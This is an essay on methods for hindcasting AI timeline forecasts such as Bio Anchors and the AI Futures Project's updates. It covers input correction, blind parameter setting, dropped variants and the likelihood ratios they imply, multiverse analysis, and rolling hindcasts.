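Correcting one input can also require changing another. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. Many readers took this as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, pointed out that the figures also support expecting it later. People had already seen how far AI had come, so if that progress had taken more computation than they thought, each extra unit of computation had achieved less.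 Someone who raises the growth rate after the fact may therefore also have to raise their estimate of how much computation powerful AI requires.

### What people expected to spend

Spending is the easiest input to adjust with hindsight. Hardware prices have decades of historical data, but spending on the largest training runs depends on a few companies' decisions, and in 2016 there were no billion-dollar runs to extrapolate from. According to OpenAI, the large-scale results of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs. Adding more GPUs brought diminishing returns, so a forecaster at the time could reasonably have expected budgets to stay small.

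The documents from the period don't suggest that a spending boom was coming. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, its backers had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a private email in February 2016 that AI lacked key ideas, and that massive clusters of computers helped but played "a less important role" than the people who had the ideas. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

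By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, and attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly. A month later he proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it. He also thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. These emails are good evidence of what insiders believed, but a hindcaster has to be careful with them because no outside forecaster could have read them at the time, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

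A forecaster in 2018 would have seen a very different trend. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, had cost about $10 million including preliminary experiments. If computation kept growing at the rate OpenAI had found, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that a private company could spend at most $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government $200 billion, or 1 per cent of the economy, about the same share as the Manhattan Project. If costs rose at that rate, private companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years.

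They came nowhere near it in that time. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* had covered the period of rapid growth, and *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3 may have cost $5–12 million, whereas a run that kept to the old trend would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

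Even after GPT-3, careful people disagreed widely about how much the largest training runs would cost. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025. She reasoned backwards from what large technology companies could afford, arriving at about $100 billion for a single run in 2040. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median of $35 million for the largest experiment by the end of 2024. Many of them applied a modest multiplier to current costs, arguing in part that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Their forecast was already too low by 2023. A simple extrapolation in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gave $380 million for 2025, with a 90 per cent range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early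 in 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

The disagreement about growth was just as wide. The next table shows how long it takes to close a gap of six orders of magnitude under different assumptions about spending. In every case, hardware and algorithms each improve 1.3-fold a year, as in the worked example that introduced the dating formula.

| Growth in spending | Orders of magnitude a year from spending | Years to close the gap |
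|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 8.4 years (superforecasters, from 2024) | 0.04 | 23 |
| Doubles every 2.5 years (Cotra, from 2025) | 0.12 | 17 |
| Epoch AI's extrapolation from 2025 | 0.20 | 14 |
| 2.5-fold a year (the recent rate in Crox's update) | 0.40 | 10 |
| Tenfold every 1.4 years (slow end of Carey's range) | 0.71 | 6 |

Starting from $10 million, the last row implies a final run costing about $350 billion, so Carey would have ruled it out. The other four rows still span 13 years. When the tournament's organisers put the superforecasters' answers into Bio Anchors, keeping Cotra's compute requirement, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending accounted for more of the change than any other input. The superforecasters assumed faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their other assumptions outweighed this.

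A hindcaster in 2026 who assumes that spending grew at a steady 2.5-fold a year leaves out the changes forecasters saw over the decade, from small budgets to a steep rise and then an apparent stall. A hindcast from 2016 needs a range of growth rates that includes little or no growth, because documents from 2016 support that at least as well as they support a boom.

### How a forecast of 2040 became 2030

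The most persuasive use of corrected inputs so far is in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's retrospective. His strongest argument is that the unusual parts of the model held up. Progress came mainly from computation, effective compute rose smoothly, and the new paradigm that critics expected to make the calculation useless had not appeared by 2026. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong on algorithmic progress. Anyone can now measure that progress, and Epoch AI did so without trying to defend an old forecast. With the measured growth rates, the Takeoff Speeds model gives about 2030. Alexander concludes that correcting two inputs would have made the forecast look prescient, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have come very close.

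The simple dating formula gives this argument some support. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. He says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At those rates, the gap closes in 22 and 12 years respectively, so the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032 even though the requirement stays the same.

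But the 2030 date comes from John Crox's 2025 update, and Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. The first replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's figures, so that effective compute grew about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The second cut the amount of effective compute needed for full automation of the economy from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a 5,000-fold reduction. Alexander's essay doesn't mention the second change. Crox takes the model's original date as about 2040, slightly earlier than the 2043 in Alexander's essay, and gives enough results to separate the effects:

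| Growth in effective compute | Requirement in operations | Date of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 10^36 | 2040 |
| 12-fold a year | 10^36 | Late 2034 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2 × 10^32 | 2032 |
| 12-fold a year | 2 × 10^32 | Late 2028 |

Lowering the requirement alone moves the date further than faster growth alone does. The two effects overlap, because faster growth shortens the time needed to cross each order of magnitude, so removing almost four of them saves less time. Crox attributes about half of the total change to the growth rates, which is right if they change first, because they then account for about five of the eleven years. If the requirement changes first, it accounts for eight years and the growth rates for about three.

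Crox got the new requirement by estimating how much AI could already do. His central guess was that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of the work in AI research and development, and he put their effective compute at about 10^27 operations. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 per cent automation to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. A system at 2.5 per cent has covered a little over half an order of magnitude, which leaves about 5.3, so the requirement is 10^27 × 10^5.3, or about 2 × 10^32 operations.

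This is a reasonable way to forecast from 2025, but it is much weaker as evidence about Bio Anchors, because it replaces the biological anchor with a measurement of systems that didn't exist when Cotra and Davidson wrote. The measurement is also mostly judgement. Crox admits that the 2.5 per cent is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible. That range moves the requirement by only about one and a half orders of magnitude, or a year and a half at the new growth rate. The width of the gap matters more, and Crox's scenarios put it anywhere from 4.5 to 8 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew much faster than Davidson thought while AI improved by the amount everyone saw, the argument from *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* suggests that the gap should be wider than six orders of magnitude, but Crox's central scenario leaves it at six.

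Crox's update also has a pair of settings that can hide each other's errors. In the Takeoff Speeds model, progress in software depends on how fast research inputs grow and on the returns to those inputs. With returns of 1.25, each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of software performance. Crox kept that value, which Epoch AI's research supports, and then raised the growth of inputs until the model reproduced the threefold yearly progress that Epoch AI had measured:

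$$2.4^{1.25} \approx 3 \qquad\qquad 1.55^{2.5} \approx 3$$

The first equation is Crox's choice. The second is an invented alternative that would match the same history with slower growth and higher returns. The two give different results once AI starts doing the research. If AI makes research inputs ten times larger, software improves 18-fold with Crox's returns of 1.25 and 316-fold with the alternative's 2.5. We can't tell from past progress which setting is right, although the speed of takeoff depends heavily on it.

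With both changes, the Takeoff Speeds model gave late 2028. The date of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios that Crox then built in spreadsheets, setting slowdowns in growth by hand for the central and conservative ones. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027–28, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. AI had not automated the whole economy by early December 2026, so the aggressive date will almost certainly prove wrong.

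The other dates can still only be compared with current opinion, which Alexander describes as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. All four dates in the table fall in that range, including the model's uncorrected date of 2040, so the comparison can't show which correction was right. It is also partly circular, because many of the people whose opinions make up the range have seen the same figures on growth in computation.

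Alexander also understates how much the choice of anchor matters. He says that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days. He adds that the choice of planning horizon makes little difference across twelve orders of magnitude. But Cotra's formula multiplies the whole requirement by the horizon, and a year is about 30 million times as long as a second. Changing the horizon from a second to a year therefore adds 7.5 of the twelve orders of magnitude, or seven years of growth even at 10.7-fold a year. If the averaging worked, it did so because the guesses were wrong in opposite directions, which Alexander concedes may have been luck.

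A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The reader suggested that social pressure might have more or less settled the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom because only one study of algorithmic progress was available, and that even rounding its figure up instead of down would have left the forecast much too late. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

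The reader makes the stronger case that Cotra was free to choose among defensible inputs. Hernandez and Brown's study reported faster gains in other fields, and the 2022 revision shows that defensible changes to other inputs could move the date by a decade. This doesn't show that Cotra adjusted anything to reach a preferred date, and the reader admitted that the suspicion is very hard to test. But that freedom weakens any retrospective that corrects one input and holds the rest fixed, because a forecaster who had started with a different growth rate might have chosen a different requirement too.

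Alexander is probably right that Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress explains much of why her date now looks late. Better growth rates alone move the date from 2040 to late 2034 in Davidson's model, and to about 2032 in the simple formula. But the closer match to 2030 depends on a new requirement chosen in 2025, so it shouldn't count in favour of the old anchors.

### Setting parameters without looking at the result

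Blind parameter setting, which means choosing the inputs before seeing what date they produce, can reduce this kind of steering. The superforecasters' tournament came close to doing this by accident. Participants answered separate questions about chip prices, the cost of the largest experiment and efficiency in image recognition. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how the organisers later put these answers into Cotra's model, which gave a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75 per cent, so they clearly hadn't picked inputs to reproduce their own view. Their spending forecast was still far too low, so blinding can stop people from steering the result without making their estimates more accurate.

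The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tried something similar on purpose in its August 2026 update, titled *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The update forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To date it, the group's model needs to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The update estimates this in three ways:

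- **Time horizon.** The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons for coding tasks, and guess the horizon that would correspond to an Automated Coder.
- **Coding uplift.** They estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and how fast that speed-up is growing.
- **Revenue.** They relate the leading AI developer's revenue to a general index of AI ability, and guess the revenue at which an Automated Coder would exist.

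The three methods gave similar dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, was struck that they did so "independently" and became slightly more confident as a result. According to a footnote, the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views but did their best not to look at results while choosing parameters, except that Eli Lifland looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

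That footnote is unusually candid, and most forecasts come with nothing like it. But avoiding the output gives limited protection when the arithmetic is easy. The simplified uplift model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives

$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

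Counted from August 2026, this is May 2028. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028. He says he didn't calculate the date in his head, and there is no reason to doubt him. But he knew what he had published four months earlier, and someone who has worked on a model for years has a good sense of whether changing a parameter will make the date earlier or later.

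The inputs were uncertain enough for such a sense to influence which values were chosen. In surveys of employees at Anthropic, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the true figure was longer. With 3.5 months, the simple formula gives November 2027 instead of May 2028. The starting value matters even more. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound for the present speed-up, moves the date to 2030.

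Kokotajlo's deference to Lifland also weakens the blinding. If Lifland changed his view of the doubling time after seeing the results, that change could have influenced Kokotajlo's estimate even though Kokotajlo had not seen any results himself. This exception matters more than it would for another method because the uplift method has the most weight in the group's combined forecast.

The three methods rely on METR's tests, surveys of engineers and company accounts, which can each be wrong for different reasons, and the revenue method might easily have given 2035. But all three set the same quantity in the same model, which uses one path for the growth of effective compute. If that path is too steep, all three dates are too early. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, notes that the data behind the path had not been updated since December. The revenue and time-horizon methods also depend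 on guessed thresholds. A forecaster could get almost any date by choosing the threshold, just as every anchor in the nine-variant example had a growth rate that fitted.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose each method has a typical error of three years, and call the correlation between any two methods' errors ρ. The typical error of their average is then

$$3 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 2\rho}{3}} \text{ years}$$

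The average has a typical error of 1.7 years if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but 2.8 years if ρ is 0.8, which is hardly better than one method alone. The true value of ρ is unknown, but it is probably well above zero because the methods share a model, a path and forecasters. The group's own judgements partly reflect this. The summary calls the agreement only "somewhat encouraging", and Halstead thought the model too confident and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

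Kokotajlo also mentions a fourth line of evidence, which is weaker still. The group estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo adds that 60 per cent would give early 2028, and calls this an interesting convergence with the other methods. But 60 per cent is outside the group's own range, and some of the same people chose the scenario's dates.

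Blinding is harder in a hindcast than in a forecast because everyone involved already knows when the milestone arrived. It helps to divide the work so that one person chooses the anchor from documents of the period, another chooses spending, and a third chooses the rate of algorithmic progress. If none of them sees the others' figures, nobody can raise one input to make up for another. Each person writes down a value, a range and the supporting documents, and someone else runs the model only after all the values are fixed.

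For a complicated model, a colleague can also multiply the starting compute by a secret number, which shifts every forecast date by an unknown amount. The hindcaster can fix programming errors and settle technical choices while looking at the shifted dates, and the colleague removes the shift at the end. This wouldn't work for the simple dating formula, since anyone can redo it by hand. If somebody changes an input after seeing the unshifted dates, perhaps for a good reason, the published hindcast should give the results from before and after the change.

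## Counting the variants that were tried and dropped

A hindcast can mislead even if every number in it is right, because readers don't see the variants that were tried and dropped. Suppose someone runs Bio Anchors from 2014 with image recognition as the proxy and gets a date nine years too late. Image recognition now seems too narrow, so the hindcaster switches to language and misses by six years. The spending trend then looks wrong because it includes university projects, so the hindcaster limits it to companies. The sixth variant comes within a year of the correct date, and the hindcaster reports only that one, because the first five felt like bad setups to be fixed before the real test could start.

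Each reason for a change may have been good, but the hindcaster looked for reasons only after a miss. If the first variant had come within a year of the correct date, the hindcaster would have reported it despite the narrow proxy and the university projects.

### Hidden choices in a single run

Some hindcasters really do run only one variant. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this is less reassuring than it sounds. They distinguish four ways to test a hypothesis:

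1. The analyst has only one possible test and runs it.
2. The analyst picks one test from many before seeing the data.
3. The analyst runs one test but picks it after seeing the data, and would have picked another if the data had been different.
4. The analyst runs many tests and reports the best.

Researchers accused of data snooping usually take this to mean that they ran many tests, and reply that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken think most of them did run only one, but chose it based on the data, making the choice that seemed obvious at each step.

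One of their examples is a 2013 study that found women more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. It compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A study of fertility and voting, in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women in the first study had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, its researchers could have left those days out too and believed they were following the literature.

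A hindcaster in 2026 who runs only one variant, on language, may still have chosen it because of what happened after 2016. If household robots had taken off and chatbots had stalled, the same person would probably have run the hindcast on robots and found that choice just as obvious. When the American Statistical Association asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had conducted, Gelman (2016) objected in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on different data.

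### How far analysts diverge without trying to

Having many people analyse the same data shows how many ways of analysing it seem reasonable, even though nobody can observe what one person would have done with different data. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) recruited 164 research teams to estimate six annual trends in a European futures market, using 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018. Every team that finished became a co-author regardless of what it found, so no team had to look for a striking result.

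The first question was whether the market had become more efficient, meaning its prices moved more like a random walk. The median estimate was a decline of 1.1 per cent a year. The middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points, compared with the roughly 3.4 points that sampling error alone would have produced. One team reported a rise of 74,491 per cent. The direction of the estimate depended on the time scale a team chose. Teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find a decline, while some that compared days with months found an increase.

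The teams disagreed less on questions that left them fewer choices, such as the share of trading done for clients. The inputs to a hindcast probably differ in the same way. Two people looking up the price of a graphics card in 2014 should get similar answers, but "algorithmic progress" is at least as open to interpretation as market efficiency. Most teams also underestimated how widely their results would vary, so a hindcaster working alone is likely to underestimate how many other variants were defensible.

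After the first round, the teams received reviews and then saw the five best-rated papers. The spread fell by 47 per cent over all feedback stages. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar experiment with 150 AI agents and American trading data. Written reviews barely changed the spread, but it collapsed once the agents saw the top-rated reports, largely because the agents copied them. If several groups read the same admired hindcast and then get similar dates, imitation may also explain their agreement.

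Analysts can disagree even when the question is precisely worded. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave each AI analyst a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, yet separate runs often reached opposite conclusions. A hindcast by many analysts would be worth trying, but the spread of its results would be hard to interpret. Unlike Menkveld's teams, who had no known answer to aim at, hindcasters know when the milestone arrived and might agree for that reason alone.

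### What a hit is worth

A likelihood ratio can be used to work out how much dropped variants weaken the evidence from a hindcast. It is the probability of a result if the model is informative divided by its probability if the model is not. Suppose a forecast counts as a hit if it is within two years of the truth, and a variant of an uninformative model hits with probability 0.15 and a variant of an informative one with probability 0.6. If the hindcaster fixed one variant in advance and it hit, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4. A reader who had given the model a 50 per cent chance of being informative should now give it 80 per cent.

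If the hindcaster tried N independent variants and reported the best, the relevant result is "at least one hit", and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1-(1-0.6)^N}{1-(1-0.15)^N}$$

| Variants tried | Chance of a hit, uninformative model | Chance of a hit, informative model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 60% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 28% | 84% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 48% | 97% | 2.0 |
| 12 | 86% | Almost 100% | 1.17 |

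With twelve variants, an uninformative model produces a hit 86 per cent of the time. An informative model can't do better than 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.17. The reader's probability that the model is informative should therefore rise from 50 per cent to at most 54 per cent.

A hindcaster who can tell at a glance which of twelve variants will succeed, and runs only that one, also has an 86 per cent chance of success with an uninformative model.

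Leaving out the failures can also hide evidence against the model that is strong enough to reverse the conclusion. If a reader learns that exactly one of the twelve variants hit, the likelihood ratio falls to about 0.001, because an informative model should have hit about seven times. With these numbers, the full set of results favours the informative model only if at least five variants hit. This calculation assumes that the variants are independent and that every variant of an informative model has the same chance of hitting, which is too simple for a real hindcast.

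### When twelve variants count as three

Variants of one model usually share most of their inputs, so they tend to hit or miss together and, like similar trading rules, count as fewer separate tries. A simple way to estimate the effect is to give each batch of twelve its own hit rate, drawn at random around the average of 15 or 60 per cent, so that the whole batch shares some of its luck. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model. The results depend on the correlation between the hits of any two variants:

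| Correlation | Chance that an uninformative batch contains a hit | Equivalent number of independent variants | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 12 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | 4.0 |

A reader who knows that the hindcaster tried twelve variants still doesn't know which row applies. Estimating the correlation would take many milestones, and a hindcast may have only one. The forecast dates give a rough idea of it, since variants whose dates always move together are close to duplicates. But two variants can give similar dates for one milestone and very different dates for another, as the nine-variant example showed.

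The 150 AI agents show that the number of runs is a poor measure of how many different variants were tried. When they estimated the trend in trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in their answers. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned no more than 0.25 points. The 150 runs therefore gave little more than two different answers. For market efficiency, no single choice accounted for more than 17 per cent of the variance, so the same number of runs gave many more different answers.

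Changing the spending trend from 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year adds almost nothing to the effective number of variants, while switching from image recognition to language may add nearly one. A report that describes what each dropped variant changed is therefore much more useful than one that only counts them.

### Which old models get a hindcast

The arithmetic is the same if twelve people each publish one forecast and nobody drops any, because readers will remember the one that came close and forget the rest. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra's model the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and credits it with expecting progress to come from computation. This is a good reason to write about Bio Anchors, but it also means the model had partly succeeded before anyone chose to retest it.

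Bio Anchors descends from older forecasts that compared computers with brains and gave many different dates. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Hans Moravec estimated that computers were about a million times too weak. He thought the gap could close in ten years, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Ten years later he gave his better-known date of 2010. Yudkowsky recounts the reasoning that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would match this by 2010. Supercomputers did so in time, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, and a year later he put human-level machines at about 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind,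 each arrived at the late 2020s.

Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't passed yet, and they look far better in December 2026 than they did in 2010. But Moravec's 1978 essay used the same brain-based method and was off by more than 35 years, so citing only Kurzweil and Legg would overstate the method's record. The forecasts also rely on similar estimates of the brain and the same trend in computer power, so even if several of them succeeded, they would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

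A fair sample needs a rule, set before anyone scores the forecasts, for which ones to include. The rule might be to include every forecast published between 1970 and 2005 that gave a date for human-level AI and explained how the forecaster got it. Each revision would count as a separate forecast, so that Moravec's 2040 couldn't replace his 2010. The rule would also have to specify which date counts when a source gives several. Moravec's 1988 book predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010 and personal computers by about 2028, and readers still disagree about which date was his forecast for human-level AI.

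Obscure forecasts belong in the sample too. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* describes its author's 2007 prediction that a machine as powerful as Moravec thought necessary for human-level AI would cost $1,000 by about 2020. By 2009, hobbyists could already afford such a machine because of graphics chips. Human-level AI did not come with it, which counts against the idea that AI arrives as soon as the hardware does. Someone who collected only famous forecasts would miss this case.

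The sample also needs rival methods. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Nobody can hindcast this view because it gives no date. A sample limited to models that can be run therefore favours those based on computation, the factor that turned out to matter. The analysis of 95 older predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite would be a better starting point than three famous names, although no collection can include forecasts that nobody kept.

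### Logs, registered lists and multiverse analysis

The simplest remedy for unreported variants is a run log, in which the software automatically saves the settings, time and output of every run, including those that crashed or gave absurd dates. Bailey and colleagues' method for calculating the probability of backtest overfitting requires the same complete record.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) shows that a log can contain evidence that a finished report leaves out. The researchers gave AI agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They told each agent which answer it believed, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, but their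 results diverged in later rounds, and their final choices widened the gap further. When the researchers scrambled the immigration data to remove any real relationship, the gap was still 40 per cent as large as before.

The finished reports gave little sign of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of them, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked. Comparing the reported model with the rest of the log would have caught only part of the bias, because by the tenth round the average logged model already leaned towards the agent's belief. A hindcaster's log has the same problem if every run in it follows from a hunch about what will fit. It also omits variants that the hindcaster worked out in their head and rejected.

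The hindcaster can go further by depositing a dated file, before running anything, that lists the variants and defines a hit. Readers would then notice a thirteenth variant added after twelve misses. Gelman and Loken recommend this kind of registration for experiments that can gather new data, but consider it "close to meaningless" for familiar public data. Hindcasts use familiar data, and someone who knows the outcome can register twelve variants that all fit it. Registration limits the number of tries but does little about hindsight, unless the list is written without access to the outcome, for example by a language model trained only on older text.

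Forecasters who don't register their analysis in advance can at least disclose the order in which they did it. In the 2022 post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn wrote that he had collected his disagreements with Cotra's model first and then found that they led to an earlier date, and that he would have argued for a later date if they had pointed that way. This addresses Gelman's question about what the analyst would have done with a different result. Most forecasters don't disclose this much, though readers have to take Hobbhahn's word for it.

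Multiverse analysis runs every combination of defensible choices instead of a single chosen variant. Four proxies, three anchors, three spending trends and three rates of algorithmic progress give 108 variants, which a simple model can run in seconds. A specification curve then sorts the results from the earliest date to the latest and marks the choices that produced each one. It shows whether the successful hindcast lies in the middle of the curve or at one end, and which choice moves the date most.

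Miao and colleagues convert a claim's position on the curve into an m-value, which measures how rarely a defensible analysis gives a result at least as extreme. For a hindcast, the natural equivalent is the share of variants that come at least as close to the true date as the reported variant. This is the earlier random-settings comparison, but with a fixed grid instead of random draws.

The answer depends on which variants are in the grid. If 90 of the 108 variants used language, a language result would look typical. The m-value has the same weakness. Miao and colleagues compared human researchers' analyses with 4,392 by AI agents, and found that 13.5 per cent of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5 per cent of the agents' range. They attribute this to selective reporting. But Gao and Xiao found that AI agents explore a narrower set of methods than people do. In Miao's comparison,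 about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried. Some of the human results may therefore look extreme only because the agents' range was too narrow.

Using AI to draw up the grid also reintroduces look-ahead bias. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) notes that its models had probably seen most of the papers, and some published criticisms of them, during training. It also used a single AI auditor to rate the options for each paper, and acknowledges that a different auditor might have rated them differently.

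### When a variant deserves to be dropped

One objection to publishing every variant is that some contain mistakes, such as confusing operations per second with total operations or using a price series that began after the vantage date. Counting these as failures would make a sound model look bad.

The hindcaster can drop variants under a rule fixed before seeing any results. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published research. One AI agent lists the choices open to the researchers, a second rates whether each option is valid, and a third then runs the remaining combinations. They applied it to ten published papers. In three of them, the second agent rejected the option behind the paper's headline result. A rule fixed in advance can therefore remove successful variants as well as failed ones, whereas a hindcaster who has already seen the variants' dates will rarely reject a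 successful one.

If a blind rule removes eight of twelve independent variants and one of the remaining four hits, the likelihood ratio is 2.0, as if the other eight had never existed. If the hindcaster instead removes the eight after seeing the dates, all twelve still count and the ratio is 1.17.

A rule for hindcasts might exclude any variant that uses data published after the vantage date. It might also exclude any anchor so low that an existing system should already have reached the target. Cotra used similar reasoning in 2020 when she doubted the anchor based on a single human lifetime. A forecaster at the vantage date could have applied either test.

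Some faults are found only after a run. In Miao's experiment, two agents with opposing beliefs each found a small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent accepted the result. The pro-immigration agent decided that differences between countries had probably distorted it, and adjusted for them. The adjustment may well have been right, but only the agent that disliked the result looked for a problem. A hindcaster who finds a fault in a variant that missed should check every other variant for the same fault, including the ones that hit, then rerun them all and publish both the original and the new dates.

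Menkveld and colleagues handled a similar problem openly. They had registered a plan to measure the spread of estimates by the standard deviation, but one team's estimate of 74,491 per cent made that measure useless, so they switched to the interquartile range. They kept the original version of the paper public and added an appendix reconciling the two versions.

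## Choosing start dates and scoring the result

Choosing a hindcast's start date with the outcome in mind can make a useless model look good, even if no later data is used and no settings are adjusted. Suppose a model always predicts that a milestone is twenty years away. If the milestone arrived in 2016, a hindcast from 1996 gets the date exactly right, while hindcasts from 2006 and 2012 miss by ten and sixteen years. Someone who reports only the 1996 run leaves out the evidence that the model is useless.

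The same thing can happen to a serious model when a trend changes speed. The largest AI training runs grew by about ten doublings in the three years to 2018, but by less than one in the next three. Suppose a hindcaster ignores better algorithms and extends the previous three years' growth to a target six orders of magnitude above the 2018 level. From 2018, the growth rate is about 1 order of magnitude a year, and the forecast is 2024. From 2021, the rate is at most 0.1, and the forecast is 2078 or later. Extending the previous six years from 2021 instead gives a forecast of about 2031. Hindsight can therefore also influence the choice of window length, especially for a series as short as METR's time horizons.

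The result also depends on the scoring date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of world population estimates and extended it until the population became infinite, on Friday 13 November 2026. They apparently meant the date as a joke. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Someone who ran the same curve from 1900 and scored it in 1965 would probably have reported success.

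The remedy is a rolling hindcast, in which researchers run the model from every date the data allow, with the same rules each time, and publish all the errors.

### Forecasting from every feasible year

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a rolling hindcast on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. Their model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by the same amount each year, plus a random shock. The procedure has four steps:

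1. Pick a vantage year and look only at the five most recent yearly changes in cost, which takes six years of data.
2. Average those changes to get the trend.
3. Extend the trend to each later year in the record, and note how far each forecast misses.
4. Move the vantage year forward by one and repeat until the data run out.

If y is the logarithm of cost, t is the vantage year and τ is the number of years ahead, the forecast is

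$$\hat{y}_{t+\tau} = y_t + \tau \times \frac{y_t - y_{t-5}}{5}$$

A technology with 13 years of data has seven vantage years and gives 28 forecasts. All 53 technologies together give 8,212 forecasts. Long records contribute far more of these than short ones, because the number of forecasts grows roughly with the square of the record's length. By the paper's counting rule, American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701, or nearly a third. Farmer and Lafond limited their main results to forecasts up to 20 years ahead, which leaves 6,391, and found that giving every technology equal weight made no important difference.

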